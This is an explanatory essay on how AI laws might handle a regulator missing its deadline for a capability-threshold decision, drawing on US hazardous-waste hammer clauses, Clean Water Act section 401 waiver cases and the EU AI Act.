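# What happens when a regulator misses its deadline to decide whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold

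## Missed deadlines and the outcomes a law can attach to them

A capability threshold is a level of ability or risk above which an AI system faces legal restrictions that other systems do not. A public body must decide whether a particular system is above the threshold, and that official finding is called a threshold decision. Legislatures often set a statutory deadline for findings of this kind, meaning a date or period in the law by which the public body must act. Public bodies often miss these deadlines. A legislature can plan for this by writing a default outcome into the law, which is the result that follows if the deadline passes without a decision.

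Suppose a developer notifies a regulator of a new model, and the law gives the regulator 90 days to decide whether the model is above the threshold. Its staff ask for test results, receive some of them, and disagree about what they mean. The 90 days pass without a decision.

### What can happen on day 91

One possible outcome is automatic restriction, in which the model counts as above the threshold and the limits apply until the regulator finds otherwise. American lawyers call this kind of provision a hammer clause. The standard example, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), is a set of 1984 amendments to US hazardous-waste law that prohibited certain disposal methods outright if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not regulated them in time.

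Under automatic clearance, if the regulator misses its deadline, the model counts as below the threshold and the developer may go ahead. Some permitting laws have a similar rule called deemed approval, which treats an application as granted if the agency doesn't refuse it in time.

Under a deemed refusal, the law treats the regulator's silence as a refusal, usually so that the applicant has something to appeal. On the day after the deadline, this looks the same as automatic restriction. But the legislature may be content for a restriction to last, whereas a deemed refusal is meant to bring the question before a court or tribunal that will decide it.

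The law can also transfer the decision to somebody else, such as a minister or a second agency. Under US fisheries law, for example, the Secretary of Commerce "may" write a fishery plan if a regional council fails to submit one in time. Plaintiffs who believed that river herring and shad were overfished sued to make the government act, but a federal appeals court held that "may" left the Secretary free to do nothing. A transfer may therefore still produce no decision unless the second office has a duty to decide, preferably by a set date.

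Finally, the law can leave a missed deadline without consequence. The regulator still owes a decision, and in the United States it also keeps the power to make one. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) explains that the Supreme Court will not assume Congress meant an agency to lose its power after a deadline unless the statute is explicit. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) points out that the opposite reading would have the odd result of letting an agency get rid of a task it never wanted by being late. Anyone who wants the agency to use its power has to press it or sue.

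### What the developer may do in the meantime

Each of these outcomes has quite different effects depending on what the developer was allowed to do on day 90. Some laws let an activity continue while officials review it, and others make the applicant wait.

| Default outcome | Developer may deploy during the review | Developer must wait during the review |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic restriction | Deployment has to stop or meet the limits | The model stays off the market, now under the threshold's limits |
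| Automatic clearance | Deployment goes on, with legal cover | The developer may release the model |
| Deemed refusal | Deployment has to stop; the developer can appeal | The wait goes on; the developer can appeal |
| Transfer | Deployment goes on while the second body decides | The wait goes on while the second body decides |
| No stated consequence | Deployment goes on until the regulator acts | The wait goes on until the regulator acts |

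The bottom row deserves the most attention because most deadlines in American law belong there. When a legislature leaves out a default, the starting position continues, so the legislature has in effect chosen that as the default. A missed deadline then works like a clearance that the regulator can later withdraw if the developer may deploy while waiting, or like a ban of unknown length if it may not.

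Two of the right-hand cells have their own names. A waiting period bars a party from proceeding until the period ends, after which the party may proceed unless the agency has objected. An affirmative determination is a positive finding that the agency must make before the activity may begin, however long the agency takes.

An AI law would need more than two possible outcomes, because training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it to the public are separate activities. A legislature could allow training and internal use during a review while forbidding release. If the law lets training continue, the model could be more capable by day 91 than the one the developer described in its notice.

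The starting position also decides who gains from delay. A developer that is already selling access to its model loses nothing when the review drags on, so it has little reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly. If the developer must wait for a decision, delay harms it and its would-be customers, and a regulator that would rather not defend a refusal can get much the same result by not deciding. Sylvester gives an example from pollution law, where factories keep emitting and public health suffers when the EPA is late with a clean-air rule, even though the law meant the burden to fall on the factories.

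### A late rule and a late decision

In the 90-day example, the threshold already exists. If the statute also tells the regulator to define the threshold by a certain date, the regulator can be late in writing the general rule or in applying that rule to a particular system.

If the rule setting the threshold is late, there is no threshold to apply to any developer, and automatic clearance would amount to suspending the law. A useful default has to be a general standard that can apply without further action by the regulator, such as a provisional threshold in the statute or the regulator's own draft rule. Congress chose the second option for food labels in 1990. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not issued final rules within 24 months, its proposed rules would become binding.

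A late decision on one model is a narrower failure, because the threshold already exists and only the finding about that model is missing. The default outcome set by law can be wrong for that model in a way no legislator could have foreseen, which is a reason to provide an appeal. The developer also holds much of the evidence, so it can affect whether the regulator meets the deadline. It gains by supplying its test results slowly if a missed deadline means clearance, and by supplying them early if it means restriction.

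In *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, was wary of deadlines both for deciding individual cases and for issuing general rules. It accepted them for some licensing and clearance cases, where a late answer would deprive the applicant and the public of a substantial benefit. For general rules, it wanted deadlines only where Congress could be fairly specific about the result and meant to leave the agency little discretion. A capability threshold fits that condition badly, since a legislature would delegate the definition precisely because it does not know where the line should go.

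Article 6 of the EU's AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, with practical examples. The Commission missed that deadline, as Hyperight reports in *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*. It released a draft on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Twelve days earlier, the law firm Arthur Cox reports, the Commission had agreed in principle to defer the high-risk duties. For systems in areas such as employment, policing and education, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The change gave companies waiting to learn whether their products were high-risk 16 more months without the duties. The deferral was part of a wider package, so the late guidelines did not necessarily cause it.

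*Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) makes the fullest argument that the default shapes what happens to a general rule. It compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards into the statute, many of which would take effect automatically if the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had not issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders therefore had a strong reason to help the bureau write something more workable. They sent in data, the bureau adjusted its limits on fees for small loans, and nobody sued. For the fees that merchants pay when a customer uses a debit card, Congress required only that they be "reasonable and proportional" to cost and left the Federal Reserve to set the number. If the Federal Reserve's rule were struck down, the fees would again be effectively unregulated. The Federal Reserve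 proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. A district court struck the rule down in 2025, and that ruling is now under appeal.

Lipton concludes that a strict default leads companies to take part in the rulemaking, while without one they have nothing to lose by fighting the rule in court. His mortgage example supports this well. The debit-card example is weaker evidence, because the first lawsuit came from merchants who wanted a lower cap, and Lipton is conjecturing when he says the Federal Reserve raised its figure out of fear of the banks. He names artificial intelligence as a field where Congress will be tempted to leave the hard choices to an agency, and warns that without a strict default this may be "closer to no regulation at all". That is plausible if a threshold rule is late and developers may deploy in the meantime. It does not follow for a late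 decision on one model, and it would be false under a law that kept models off the market until the regulator acted.

### Why agencies are late, and why little happens when they are

American agencies often miss their deadlines. In *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, Atherley (2015) counted more than 1,400 missed between 1995 and 2014 and put the compliance rate at 46 to 51 percent, depending on which deadlines are included. Wu cites a government audit that found the EPA late on 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act. Wu also cites data from Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), in which the average overrun was about 386 days. Most of these figures concern rules. There is less data on decisions in individual cases, but ACUS studied both kinds and found "a substantial degree of noncompliance" with every time limit it examined.

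Agencies miss some deadlines because they lack money or staff. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process an application to build a nuclear waste facility at Yucca Mountain. The Department of Energy applied in 2008, but Congress then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012, according to *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos 2023), the department had about $25 million left for a process it expected to cost $14 million a month, enough for less than two months. The commission missed its deadline, and more diligence could not have prevented that. The failure was of the same kind as in the 90-day example, a late decision on a single application.

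Some deadlines were never realistic. A federal rule takes one to two years on average, according to the Congressional Research Service, yet Dodd-Frank called for more than 400 rules within a year. Politics also causes delay. Sylvester describes a new president's appointees stalling because they dislike the statute, and a new Congress cutting the agency's budget for the same reason. Lawsuits add further delay, because an agency that expects a challenge takes longer to build its record, and one that loses a case over a missed deadline may have to pull staff off other overdue work. When plaintiffs asked a court in Washington to compel nine EPA rules, the court had already compelled more than 30 others the year before.

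Some questions are also hard to answer in the time allowed, including questions about AI capability. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. One such evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which fits inside a 90-day review. Reliability is a larger problem. Since May 2026, METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A regulator with a threshold above 16 hours could therefore finish the test on schedule and still not know whether the model had crossed it.

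Congress rarely attaches a penalty to a missed deadline. Wu argues that an effective penalty usually requires the legislature to specify what will happen if the agency doesn't decide, and legislatures delegate decisions because they cannot or will not specify them. Courts can order a late agency to act but generally cannot tell it what to decide, and they very seldom impose fines. Outside pressure does seem to help, since Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80 percent of court-set deadlines, well above their record with deadlines set by Congress. Part of that gap may come from judges choosing more achievable dates, because a court can allow more time where an agency acting in good faith could not comply.

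Delay does more harm when the thing under review keeps changing. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, current in October 2026, reports that the time horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to METR's fit. On that trend, the time horizon would grow by about 60 percent during a 90-day review, and roughly eightfold over the 386 days by which the average American rule overran its deadline.

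## When the clock starts, stops and runs out

An average overrun of 386 days includes only the deadlines that agencies openly missed. A review can also run long without missing its deadline. The agency or the applicant can change when the period begins, stop it partway through, or issue something on the last day that passes for a decision. A default outcome gives both sides more reason to do this, because each may want to control whether the deadline arrives.

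Americans have litigated many of these moves under section 401 of the Clean Water Act. Anyone who needs a federal licence for a project that may discharge into navigable waters must first ask the state where the discharge originates to certify that it will meet water-quality requirements. The state can refuse, which blocks the licence, or certify with conditions. But if it "fails or refuses to act" within a reasonable period of at most one year after receiving the request, it loses both powers, which lawyers call waiver. Waiver is a narrow kind of automatic clearance, because a federal agency still decides whether to license the project. For dams and interstate gas pipelines, that agency is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

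### Starting the clock

Section 401 starts the year on "receipt" of a request but does not define a request. New York's environmental agency argued that its year began only once it judged an application complete. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in 2018 because a state could otherwise delay the start indefinitely by asking for more information. The Second Circuit's *New York State Dep't of Env't Conservation v. Fed. Energy Regul* (2021) repeats that reasoning. Under the ruling, however, an applicant can file a request with little information and let the year run while officials seek the rest.

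The EPA's 2023 rule let each state add its own items to what a certification request must contain. In January 2026, the agency proposed replacing those additions with a single federal list, which includes the federal application, a description and map of the discharges, and any water-quality material the applicant already has (EPA 2026). If an item were missing, the clock would not start. The proposal separates the information needed to begin a review from the information needed to finish one. A state could ask for more during the year, and could refuse certification if the applicant didn't supply it.

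The final rule keeps the single checklist. ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 2 February 2027. The California Attorney General and counterparts in other states had argued that such a short list would make decisions less efficient. They have a point, because a state that starts with less information must spend more of its year requesting the rest. Applicants and regulators can also disagree over whether an item on a fixed list, such as a map, is good enough. A law can limit such disputes by treating a file as complete unless the regulator names the missing items within, say, ten days.

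### Stopping and extending the clock

Many laws stop the clock while the agency waits for missing information, a practice called tolling. Suppose a regulator with 90 days sends three requests, one after another, and the developer takes 30 days to answer each. The regulator can decide on calendar day 180 and still be on time. An agency can therefore extend its deadline by asking a question it doesn't need answered, and an applicant can extend it by answering slowly.

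Section 401 has no provision for pausing the clock, and the Second Circuit ruled in 2021 that the parties could not get the same effect by agreement. National Fuel, an energy company, planned to build a 99-mile gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to upstate New York. New York received the company's request for certification on 2 March 2016 and twice asked for more information. By January 2017, the state could see that it would not finish its public comment process within the one-year limit. The two sides agreed to treat the request as received on 8 April 2016, which gave the state 36 more days. The state refused certification on 7 April 2017. National Fuel later argued that the real deadline had passed in March, and both FERC and the Second Circuit agreed.

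The state lost its veto by relying on the extension, even though the extension was short and the company had signed it. An agency that misses a deadline under American law can usually still act, but section 401 sets a consequence for lateness, so a late refusal has no effect. Any regulator that relies on an extension the statute does not allow runs the same risk. The applicant can accept the extra time, wait for the decision, and challenge the extension if the regulator refuses.

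FERC was stretching a deadline of its own in the same case. Anyone who wants to challenge a FERC pipeline order in court must first ask the commission to reconsider. If it does not act within 30 days, the challenger may treat the request as denied (a deemed refusal) and sue. FERC commonly issued "tolling orders" that extended the 30 days indefinitely, and it took almost eight months to answer New York. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that these orders could not keep challengers out of court, because the statute allowed FERC to grant or deny a request, or to cancel or modify the original order, but not to give itself more time.

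Section 401 sets a one-year maximum, but the EPA's rules let the state and the federal agency agree on a shorter period and later extend it within that limit. If they can't agree, the period is six months. FERC's *Establishing Reasonable Period of Time* (2024) avoids the negotiation by giving states the full year in every FERC case.

### Withdrawing a request and filing it again

States and applicants found another way around the one-year limit. Before the year ended, the applicant withdrew its request and refiled it, and the state treated the new filing as the start of a new year. They often had a good reason, because environmental studies can take longer than a year, and a state that didn't yet have the results had to certify anyway, refuse, or lose its say. But the practice also allowed very long delays. When the parties in the leading case filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications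 before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, and four had been pending for more than a decade.

That case began with dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. The federal licence expired in 2006, and the owner, PacifiCorp, kept operating on annual extensions. In 2010 the company, both states and several other parties signed a settlement meant to lead to the dams' removal. The settlement put the state reviews on hold while the parties waited for federal money that never came, and it required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests as often as necessary to avoid a waiver. PacifiCorp did so each year in a one-page letter. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the settlement, and in 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their authority. FERC declined because it considered each refiling a new request with its own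 one-year deadline.

In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit sided with the Tribe. PacifiCorp had repeatedly sent the same request, and the file had been ready for review for more than ten years. The court called the states' conduct "deliberate and contractual idleness" and held that it was a failure to act. It declined to decide how different a request must be to count as new. The Supreme Court left the ruling in place that December, according to Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case*.

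The court stated broadly that withdrawing and resubmitting an application does not start a new period, but the case involved a written agreement to delay. Later decisions mostly kept to those narrower facts instead of applying the broad statement. FERC found a waiver where California had explicitly asked an applicant to withdraw and refile over five years. Two other appeals courts found no waiver where the applicant had acted for its own reasons, even if the state went along.

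The D.C. Circuit adopted the same distinction in *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Judge Edwards, 2025), a case about a small Vermont hydroelectric project. The village applied for certification in January 2014, then withdrew and refiled twice while it negotiated with the state and produced new data. Vermont eventually certified the project with conditions, which the village challenged unsuccessfully in state court. The village then argued that Vermont had waived its certification authority by allowing the withdrawals. The D.C. Circuit rejected this because Morrisville had withdrawn to give itself time to negotiate. Two months later it rejected a similar claim by a Californian irrigation district, again for lack of evidence that the state had coordinated the delay (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

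This approach is fair to states, but it makes the deadline depend on who wanted the delay, and the evidence is often mixed. The village of Morrisville produced internal correspondence about a suggestion from state officials that it withdraw. In the same records, the village weighed how likely it was to face onerous conditions if it did not. Edwards also notes that the owner of an existing dam may welcome delay, because it can keep operating under its old licence and put off stricter environmental standards.

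The EPA has repeatedly changed its rule on whether states may ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit. It barred states from asking for withdrawals in 2020 and lifted the ban in 2023. On 2 December 2026, EPA (2026) announced that states and Tribes could no longer ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit. In its January proposal, the agency said it preferred to ban the request itself because a test of intent would be hard to apply. The ban's effect is limited because an applicant that expects a refusal may still withdraw without being asked.

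### What counts as a decision

A state that is short of time can also refuse a request "without prejudice", which lets the applicant file again. California did this repeatedly to two irrigation districts, which argued that the refusals amounted to a waiver. The National Law Review recounts that the D.C. Circuit upheld FERC's view that such a refusal is still an act, and dismissed the worry that a state could keep refusing indefinitely. For the applicant, the practical result is close to withdrawing and refiling, except that a refusal puts a decision on the record that the applicant can challenge.

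The law must also say which step the regulator has to complete by the deadline. The EPA announced its new section 401 rule on 2 December 2026 and published it on 4 December. If its deadline had been 3 December, it would have been on time if the law counted the announcement, but late if the law counted publication. For a threshold decision, the best test is probably whether the regulator has delivered a written finding to the developer by the deadline. If signing an internal memo were enough, the regulator could meet the deadline while the developer still had no answer.

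### Shutdowns and missing quorums

A government shutdown can leave an agency unable to decide, because many federal employees are barred from working when Congress fails to pass a budget. But the agency's statutory deadlines do not automatically stop. The 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November, nearly half the length of a 90-day review.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let one of its clocks run during the shutdown. Under a 1933 law, a company's registration of new shares takes effect 20 days after filing unless the company postpones it, which companies normally do so that SEC staff can finish their review. During the shutdown, the staff told companies that they could drop the postponement and rely on the 20 days, even if the filing did not yet include a price. Navan, a travel-software company, went public this way at the end of October. Some clocks at the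 FDA could not start. Without a budget, the agency had no authority to collect the new year's application fees, so it could not accept new drug applications that required a fee.

Congress has sometimes settled the question in advance. A 2018 law stops every deadline of the committee that reviews foreign investments for national-security risks whenever its funding lapses. The EPA's 2023 water rule gave states an automatic extension for events such as a "government closure". In its January proposal, the EPA planned to replace this with extensions agreed between the state and the federal agency, never beyond one year. That would work badly in a sudden closure because nobody would be at work to negotiate, although the EPA suggests that agencies make standing agreements beforehand.

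If an AI law has no provision for government shutdowns, a budget dispute could clear a model that nobody had examined under automatic clearance, or take a product off the market for reasons unrelated to its risk under automatic restriction. Stopping the clock avoids both outcomes, but the rule on whether developers may deploy during the review then stays in place for as long as the shutdown lasts. If that rule allows deployment, the legislature may want to keep a small team working through the shutdown, with authority to impose temporary limits.

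A commission can have money and staff but too few members to vote. FERC needs three commissioners for a quorum. It conditionally approved National Fuel's pipeline on 3 February 2017, the last day before it lost its quorum for six months. Electricity rates were a greater worry because a proposed rate can take effect after 60 days if FERC does nothing, so before the quorum lapsed, the commissioners gave staff the power to accept and suspend rate filings.

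A tied vote can have the same effect as no vote. In 2014 FERC's four sitting commissioners split evenly over the results of a New England electricity auction, and the results took effect automatically. When opponents sued, the D.C. Circuit held in *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016) that there was no order for it to review. Congress changed the law in 2018 so that opponents can challenge a rate that takes effect through a tie or a missing quorum. A legislature that gives threshold decisions to a commission would need a similar provision.

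### What could start the clock for an AI model

The clock under Section 401 starts with an application. But an AI developer may not need permission to train or release a model. If there is no application, the law has to choose another event to start the clock.

| Trigger | When the clock starts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's notice | The regulator receives the notice | The developer files late or not at all |
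| Compute level | Training passes a set amount of computation | Training may be unfinished, and a capable model may stay below the level |
| Test result | The model reaches a set score | The developer may put off the test, or the test may be unreliable |
| Incident | Someone reports serious harm or a near miss | The model is probably already in use |

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can count it, and usually plan it, before the model exists. But this also means a 90-day review could end before there is a finished model to test, as it would if training passed the threshold in its first month and lasted five. A test result is closer to what the legislature cares about, but using it as the trigger gives the developer a reason not to test. It would also tie a legal deadline to measurements that METR already considers unreliable for the most capable models.

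A law can use one trigger for the developer's duty to notify and another for the regulator's decision period. As enacted, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. A similar law could start the decision period only when the regulator has both the notice and a model it can test.

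The choice of trigger also depends on the default outcome. If a missed deadline clears the model, the developer wants the clock to start early. Starting it when the developer files a notice is then fairly safe, because a developer that doesn't file can't be cleared by default. If a missed deadline restricts the model, a developer that is already deploying it would rather the clock never started, so the regulator needs the power to start it, for instance after an incident or a test by an outside group.

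### Access to the model, and changes to it

The EPA's checklist covers material that an applicant already has. For an AI model, much of the important evidence may not exist until someone runs the tests, and the developer controls the test conditions. The developer can make the model look less capable than it is by offering a version that refuses dangerous requests, limiting the number of queries, or withholding tools that customers will use. The clock should therefore start only when the regulator has working access to a specified version as well as the required documents.

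If the regulator loses access to the model partway through its assessment, stopping the clock protects the regulator only if the developer must wait for a decision before deploying. A developer that is already deploying the model would gain from the pause. It would then be better for the regulator to keep the clock running and decide on the evidence it has, with the power to treat missing access as a reason to find the model above the threshold.

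The developer may also change the model during the review by training it further, connecting it to new tools, or replacing it with a successor under the same name. In *Hoopa Valley*, the D.C. Circuit left open how different a request must be to count as new, and an AI regulator would face that question routinely. If every update restarts the clock, a developer that may deploy in the meantime can postpone a decision indefinitely with small releases. But if updates never restart it, automatic clearance could cover a model much more capable than the one the regulator tested.

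The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models generally treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. This works well for continuing duties, such as keeping documentation up to date, because the developer can't escape them by renaming the product. It works less well for a one-time finding with a deadline, which has to be about a fixed version of the model.

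One solution is to apply the deadline to a stored copy of the version the developer submitted. An update would not stop that review, and any clearance would cover only the stored version and changes below a stated size. A larger change would start a second review with its own deadline, while the first continued. Defining a larger change is hard. Added training compute is easy to count, but new tools or modest further training can greatly improve a model, so the law would probably also need a short set of repeat tests. The regulator would have to run those tests on each major release, and a developer that releases every few weeks could have several reviews running at once.

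## Automatic restriction: the hazardous-waste hammers and their successors

Congress wrote the best-known hammer clauses in American law in 1984, after an ordinary deadline for hazardous-waste rules had failed. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 gave the EPA 18 months to write rules covering such waste from the factory to final disposal. The agency missed the deadline, and Hill (1991), in *An Overview of RCRA*, attributes this to the Carter administration, which gave the work little money. Citizens sued, and the EPA issued the main rules in three stages under a court order, the last in July 1982, more than four years late.

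### Why Congress distrusted the EPA

The Reagan administration took office in 1981 with plans to loosen environmental rules. In February 1982 the EPA's administrator, Anne Burford, suspended a ban on putting drums of liquid hazardous waste in landfills, without notice or public comment. Pressure from Congress and the public brought the ban back 18 days later, but by then thousands of drums had gone into at least three landfills run by Chemical Waste Management. A lawyer for that company was Burford's personal consultant at the time, according to Ottinger's *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984* (1985). Burford resigned in March 1983 while six House subcommittees were investigating the agency's former managers.

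Ottinger, who sat in Congress until 1985, also blamed the White House budget office, which could delay or weaken an EPA rule. Under an ordinary deadline, the office could prevent new limits by blocking the rule. A hammer clause removed that advantage because strict limits would apply anyway.

Delay also saved waste producers money. At least 80 percent of regulated hazardous waste went into landfills, open ponds or deep wells. One large disposal company put the cost of land disposal at one to three cents a pound, compared with 15 to 20 cents for incineration. In 1983 the EPA found that more than 70 percent of the ponds receiving hazardous waste had no liner to stop it from seeping into groundwater.

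The *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* declared land disposal "the least favored method" of managing hazardous waste. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and President Reagan signed it on 8 November 1984. Two EPA lawyers, Mugdan and Adler, concluded in *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* that Congress no longer trusted the agency to fill in the details and had chosen to act as "its own regulatory agency". Senator Steven Symms of Idaho objected, telling the Senate that "writing regulations is not our job". He read out provisions on the permeability of landfill liners and the electrical resistance of soil around steel tanks.

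The sponsors checked that the EPA could keep to the timetable. Senator John Chafee had the agency's hazardous-waste director, Lee Thomas, attend the drafting sessions and testify that the dates were reasonable. But the Act's general authorization, $70 million for 1985 and $80 million for 1986, was no higher than the $80 million authorized for 1982.

### What the Act banned, and when

The bans are in section 6924 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Congress banned land disposal of the most worrying wastes from fixed dates, unless the EPA found that a ban wasn't needed. It told the EPA to rank the other wastes by hazard and volume, divide the list into thirds, and decide on each third by a set date.

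| Date | Wastes | What applied if the EPA had made no decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1986 (24 months) | Certain solvents and wastes containing dioxins | Ban on land disposal, except in deep wells |
| 8 July 1987 (32 months) | The "California list" | Ban on land disposal, except in deep wells |
| 8 August 1988 (45 months) | Solvents, dioxins and the California list, in deep wells | Ban on deep-well injection |
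| 8 August 1988 (45 months) | First third of the remaining wastes | Soft hammer |
| 8 June 1989 (55 months) | Second third | Soft hammer |
| 8 May 1990 (66 months) | Last third, and anything still undecided | Hard hammer: ban on all land disposal |

For the California list, Congress wrote numerical thresholds into the law that would apply even if the EPA did nothing. The list covered liquid wastes with at least 500 milligrams of lead or arsenic per litre, or 20 of mercury, along with strong acids and several other groups. The EPA had to tighten these limits if health required it, but the provision did not let it relax them.

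A waste could escape the bans in one of two ways. The EPA could approve a disposal method if someone showed, "to a reasonable degree of certainty", that nothing hazardous would leave the site for as long as the waste stayed hazardous. Rosbe and Gulley (1984), in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, thought this test "nearly impossible to satisfy". The practical option was to treat the waste to a standard set by the EPA and then bury what was left. But if the EPA hadn't set a standard, the ban was total. Companies that wanted to keep using landfills therefore needed the EPA to finish its rules.

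The soft hammer was much milder. If the EPA missed its 1988 or 1989 deadline for a waste, the producer could still send it to a landfill or pond on two conditions. The site had to meet the Act's standards for new facilities, which generally meant two liners, groundwater monitoring and, for landfills, a system to collect liquid draining through the waste. The producer also had to certify that it had looked into treatment and that the site was "the only practical alternative to treatment currently available". These conditions lasted until the EPA decided on the waste or the hard hammer took effect. As worded, they covered only landfills and ponds, although the Act's definition of land disposal also included waste piles and injection wells.

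The hard hammer banned every form of land disposal for any waste the EPA had not ruled on by 8 May 1990. This default could be stricter than a correct decision, because it banned even methods the EPA would have had to allow if it had found them safe in time. Rosbe and Gulley warned of "an irrational and unintended result" if Congress had meant some land disposal to continue.

Congress let the EPA postpone a restriction on a particular waste for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat it. An individual company could get another year, renewable once, if it had a binding contract for new capacity that circumstances beyond its control had delayed. A ban due in May 1990 could therefore start as late as May 1994 for some companies. In the meantime, landfills and ponds taking the waste had to meet the Act's technical standards. For those sites, a postponed hard hammer was no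 stricter than the soft hammer, and it did not require the certificate. The EPA still had to act to grant a postponement, but judging whether the country had enough incinerators was easier than judging whether a buried chemical would stay in place for centuries.

The Act also stopped companies from waiting out a ban by stockpiling. They could store a banned waste only to build up enough for proper treatment or disposal. The EPA took this to rule out indefinite storage even where no treatment existed yet. Three national electric-utility associations and 73 power companies challenged that reading, according to Judge Buckley's opinion for the D.C. Circuit. At its harshest, the design could leave a company with waste that it could not legally bury or store and had no approved way to treat.

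### What happened at each date

The EPA missed fewer of these deadlines than observers had expected. Rosbe and Gulley had doubted that it could meet them even with industry urging it on, and Ottinger had thought it would probably miss several.

The EPA published its rule on solvents and dioxins on 7 November 1986, one day before the ban. Its January proposal had combined two tests, one based on what the best available treatment could achieve and the other on the safe level of each chemical. Companies would have been allowed to stop at the safe level even where treatment could do better. Eleven members of Congress objected, according to Quimbee's *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, and the final rule used only the technology test. This probably made the rule easier to finish, since measuring what an incinerator achieves is simpler than establishing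 a safe dose.

The treatment industry's trade group, an environmental organization and chemical manufacturers sued. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. U.S. E.P.A.* (1989), the D.C. Circuit found the rule consistent with the Act but sent one part back for a better explanation. The court noted that for solvents and dioxins Congress had "declined to wait" for the EPA's phased program. The ban already had a start date, and the agency's job was to define the exceptions.

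The EPA issued a rule for the California list in 1987, and the treatment companies sued over that as well. Judge Ginsburg wrote for a divided court in that second case, *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council*. In 1990, the D.C. Circuit generally upheld the agency's rules for deep wells, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*.

The soft-hammer dates went less smoothly. In August 1988, the EPA's rule for the first third set treatment standards for some wastes and requirements for those that would fall under the soft hammer. In June 1989, its rule for the second third set standards for some of the wastes left over from the first, but not all. The agency had also moved some difficult wastes to the last third, including sludges from oil refining and mixtures of hazardous and radioactive waste, so the remaining work all came due in May 1990. The final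 rule covered the last third, the soft-hammer wastes from the first two, the rescheduled wastes and five newly listed ones.

The EPA issued that rule on 8 May 1990, the last possible day, but the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, did not publish it until 1 June. It also published the rules for the first and second thirds nine and 15 days after their deadlines, according to the dates in Needleman (1994), in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. If the Act had counted publication as the decision, the hard hammer would have been in force for more than three weeks.

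The EPA was more punctual when the default was more severe. It had a rule ready each time a full ban was due, but missed the soft-hammer deadlines for some wastes. Congress attached no default to one deadline, which gave the EPA six months to decide whether to ban land disposal of any waste it newly identified as hazardous after 1984. In 1990 the agency adopted a new test for toxic waste that covered 25 more substances, including benzene. Almost three years after the test took effect, the EPA was still only proposing disposal rules for newly identified wastes.

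This is good evidence that the defaults mattered, because the agency, the statute and the type of decision were the same throughout. But the comparison has three weaknesses. Work with hammers may have taken staff away from work without them, in which case the hammers caused some of the lateness elsewhere. The EPA also had less reason to hurry with soft-hammer wastes when it knew everything had to be finished by May 1990. And it had new leadership by then, including Thomas, who became administrator after vouching for the timetable.

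### A rule written against the clock

The EPA issued the May 1990 rule on time, but part of it was poor. The rule dealt mainly with "characteristic" wastes, which count as hazardous because they catch fire easily, corrode other materials, react violently or contain toxic chemicals that can leach out. These wastes made up more than half of the hazardous waste the United States produced each year. If the EPA had missed the deadline, putting most of it in the ground would have been illegal.

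The difficult question was whether a company could treat such waste by diluting it. Enough water will stop a liquid from being flammable or corrosive, but any poisons in it remain. The EPA's 1989 proposal had mostly argued against dilution, warning that diluting flammable waste could release harmful vapours, that diluting corrosive waste did nothing about other hazardous chemicals in it, and that many reactive wastes would react violently with water. The final rule nevertheless allowed dilution for most wastes in these three groups, though the agency acknowledged that this did not necessarily deal with the toxic chemicals. Needleman says that lack of time and the pressure of the hammers led the agency to put the problem off indefinitely.

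Companies, trade associations and environmental groups filed 14 petitions against the rule. In *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), the D.C. Circuit upheld much of it, including the EPA's power to require treatment beyond the point where a waste stops being flammable or corrosive. But the court held that dilution counts as treatment only if it leaves no chemicals that endanger health or the environment, and it struck down the dilution standard for flammable and corrosive wastes. It also sent the lead and chromium standards back to the EPA because the agency seemed to have relied on data that did not support its conclusions.

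Time pressure may not explain all of this, since industry had argued throughout for lighter treatment and the EPA might have given way on dilution even with another year. But a hammer penalizes an agency only for having no rule by the deadline, however weak the rule is. With half the country's hazardous waste at stake, it was much safer for the EPA to issue a weak rule on 8 May than a good one in August.

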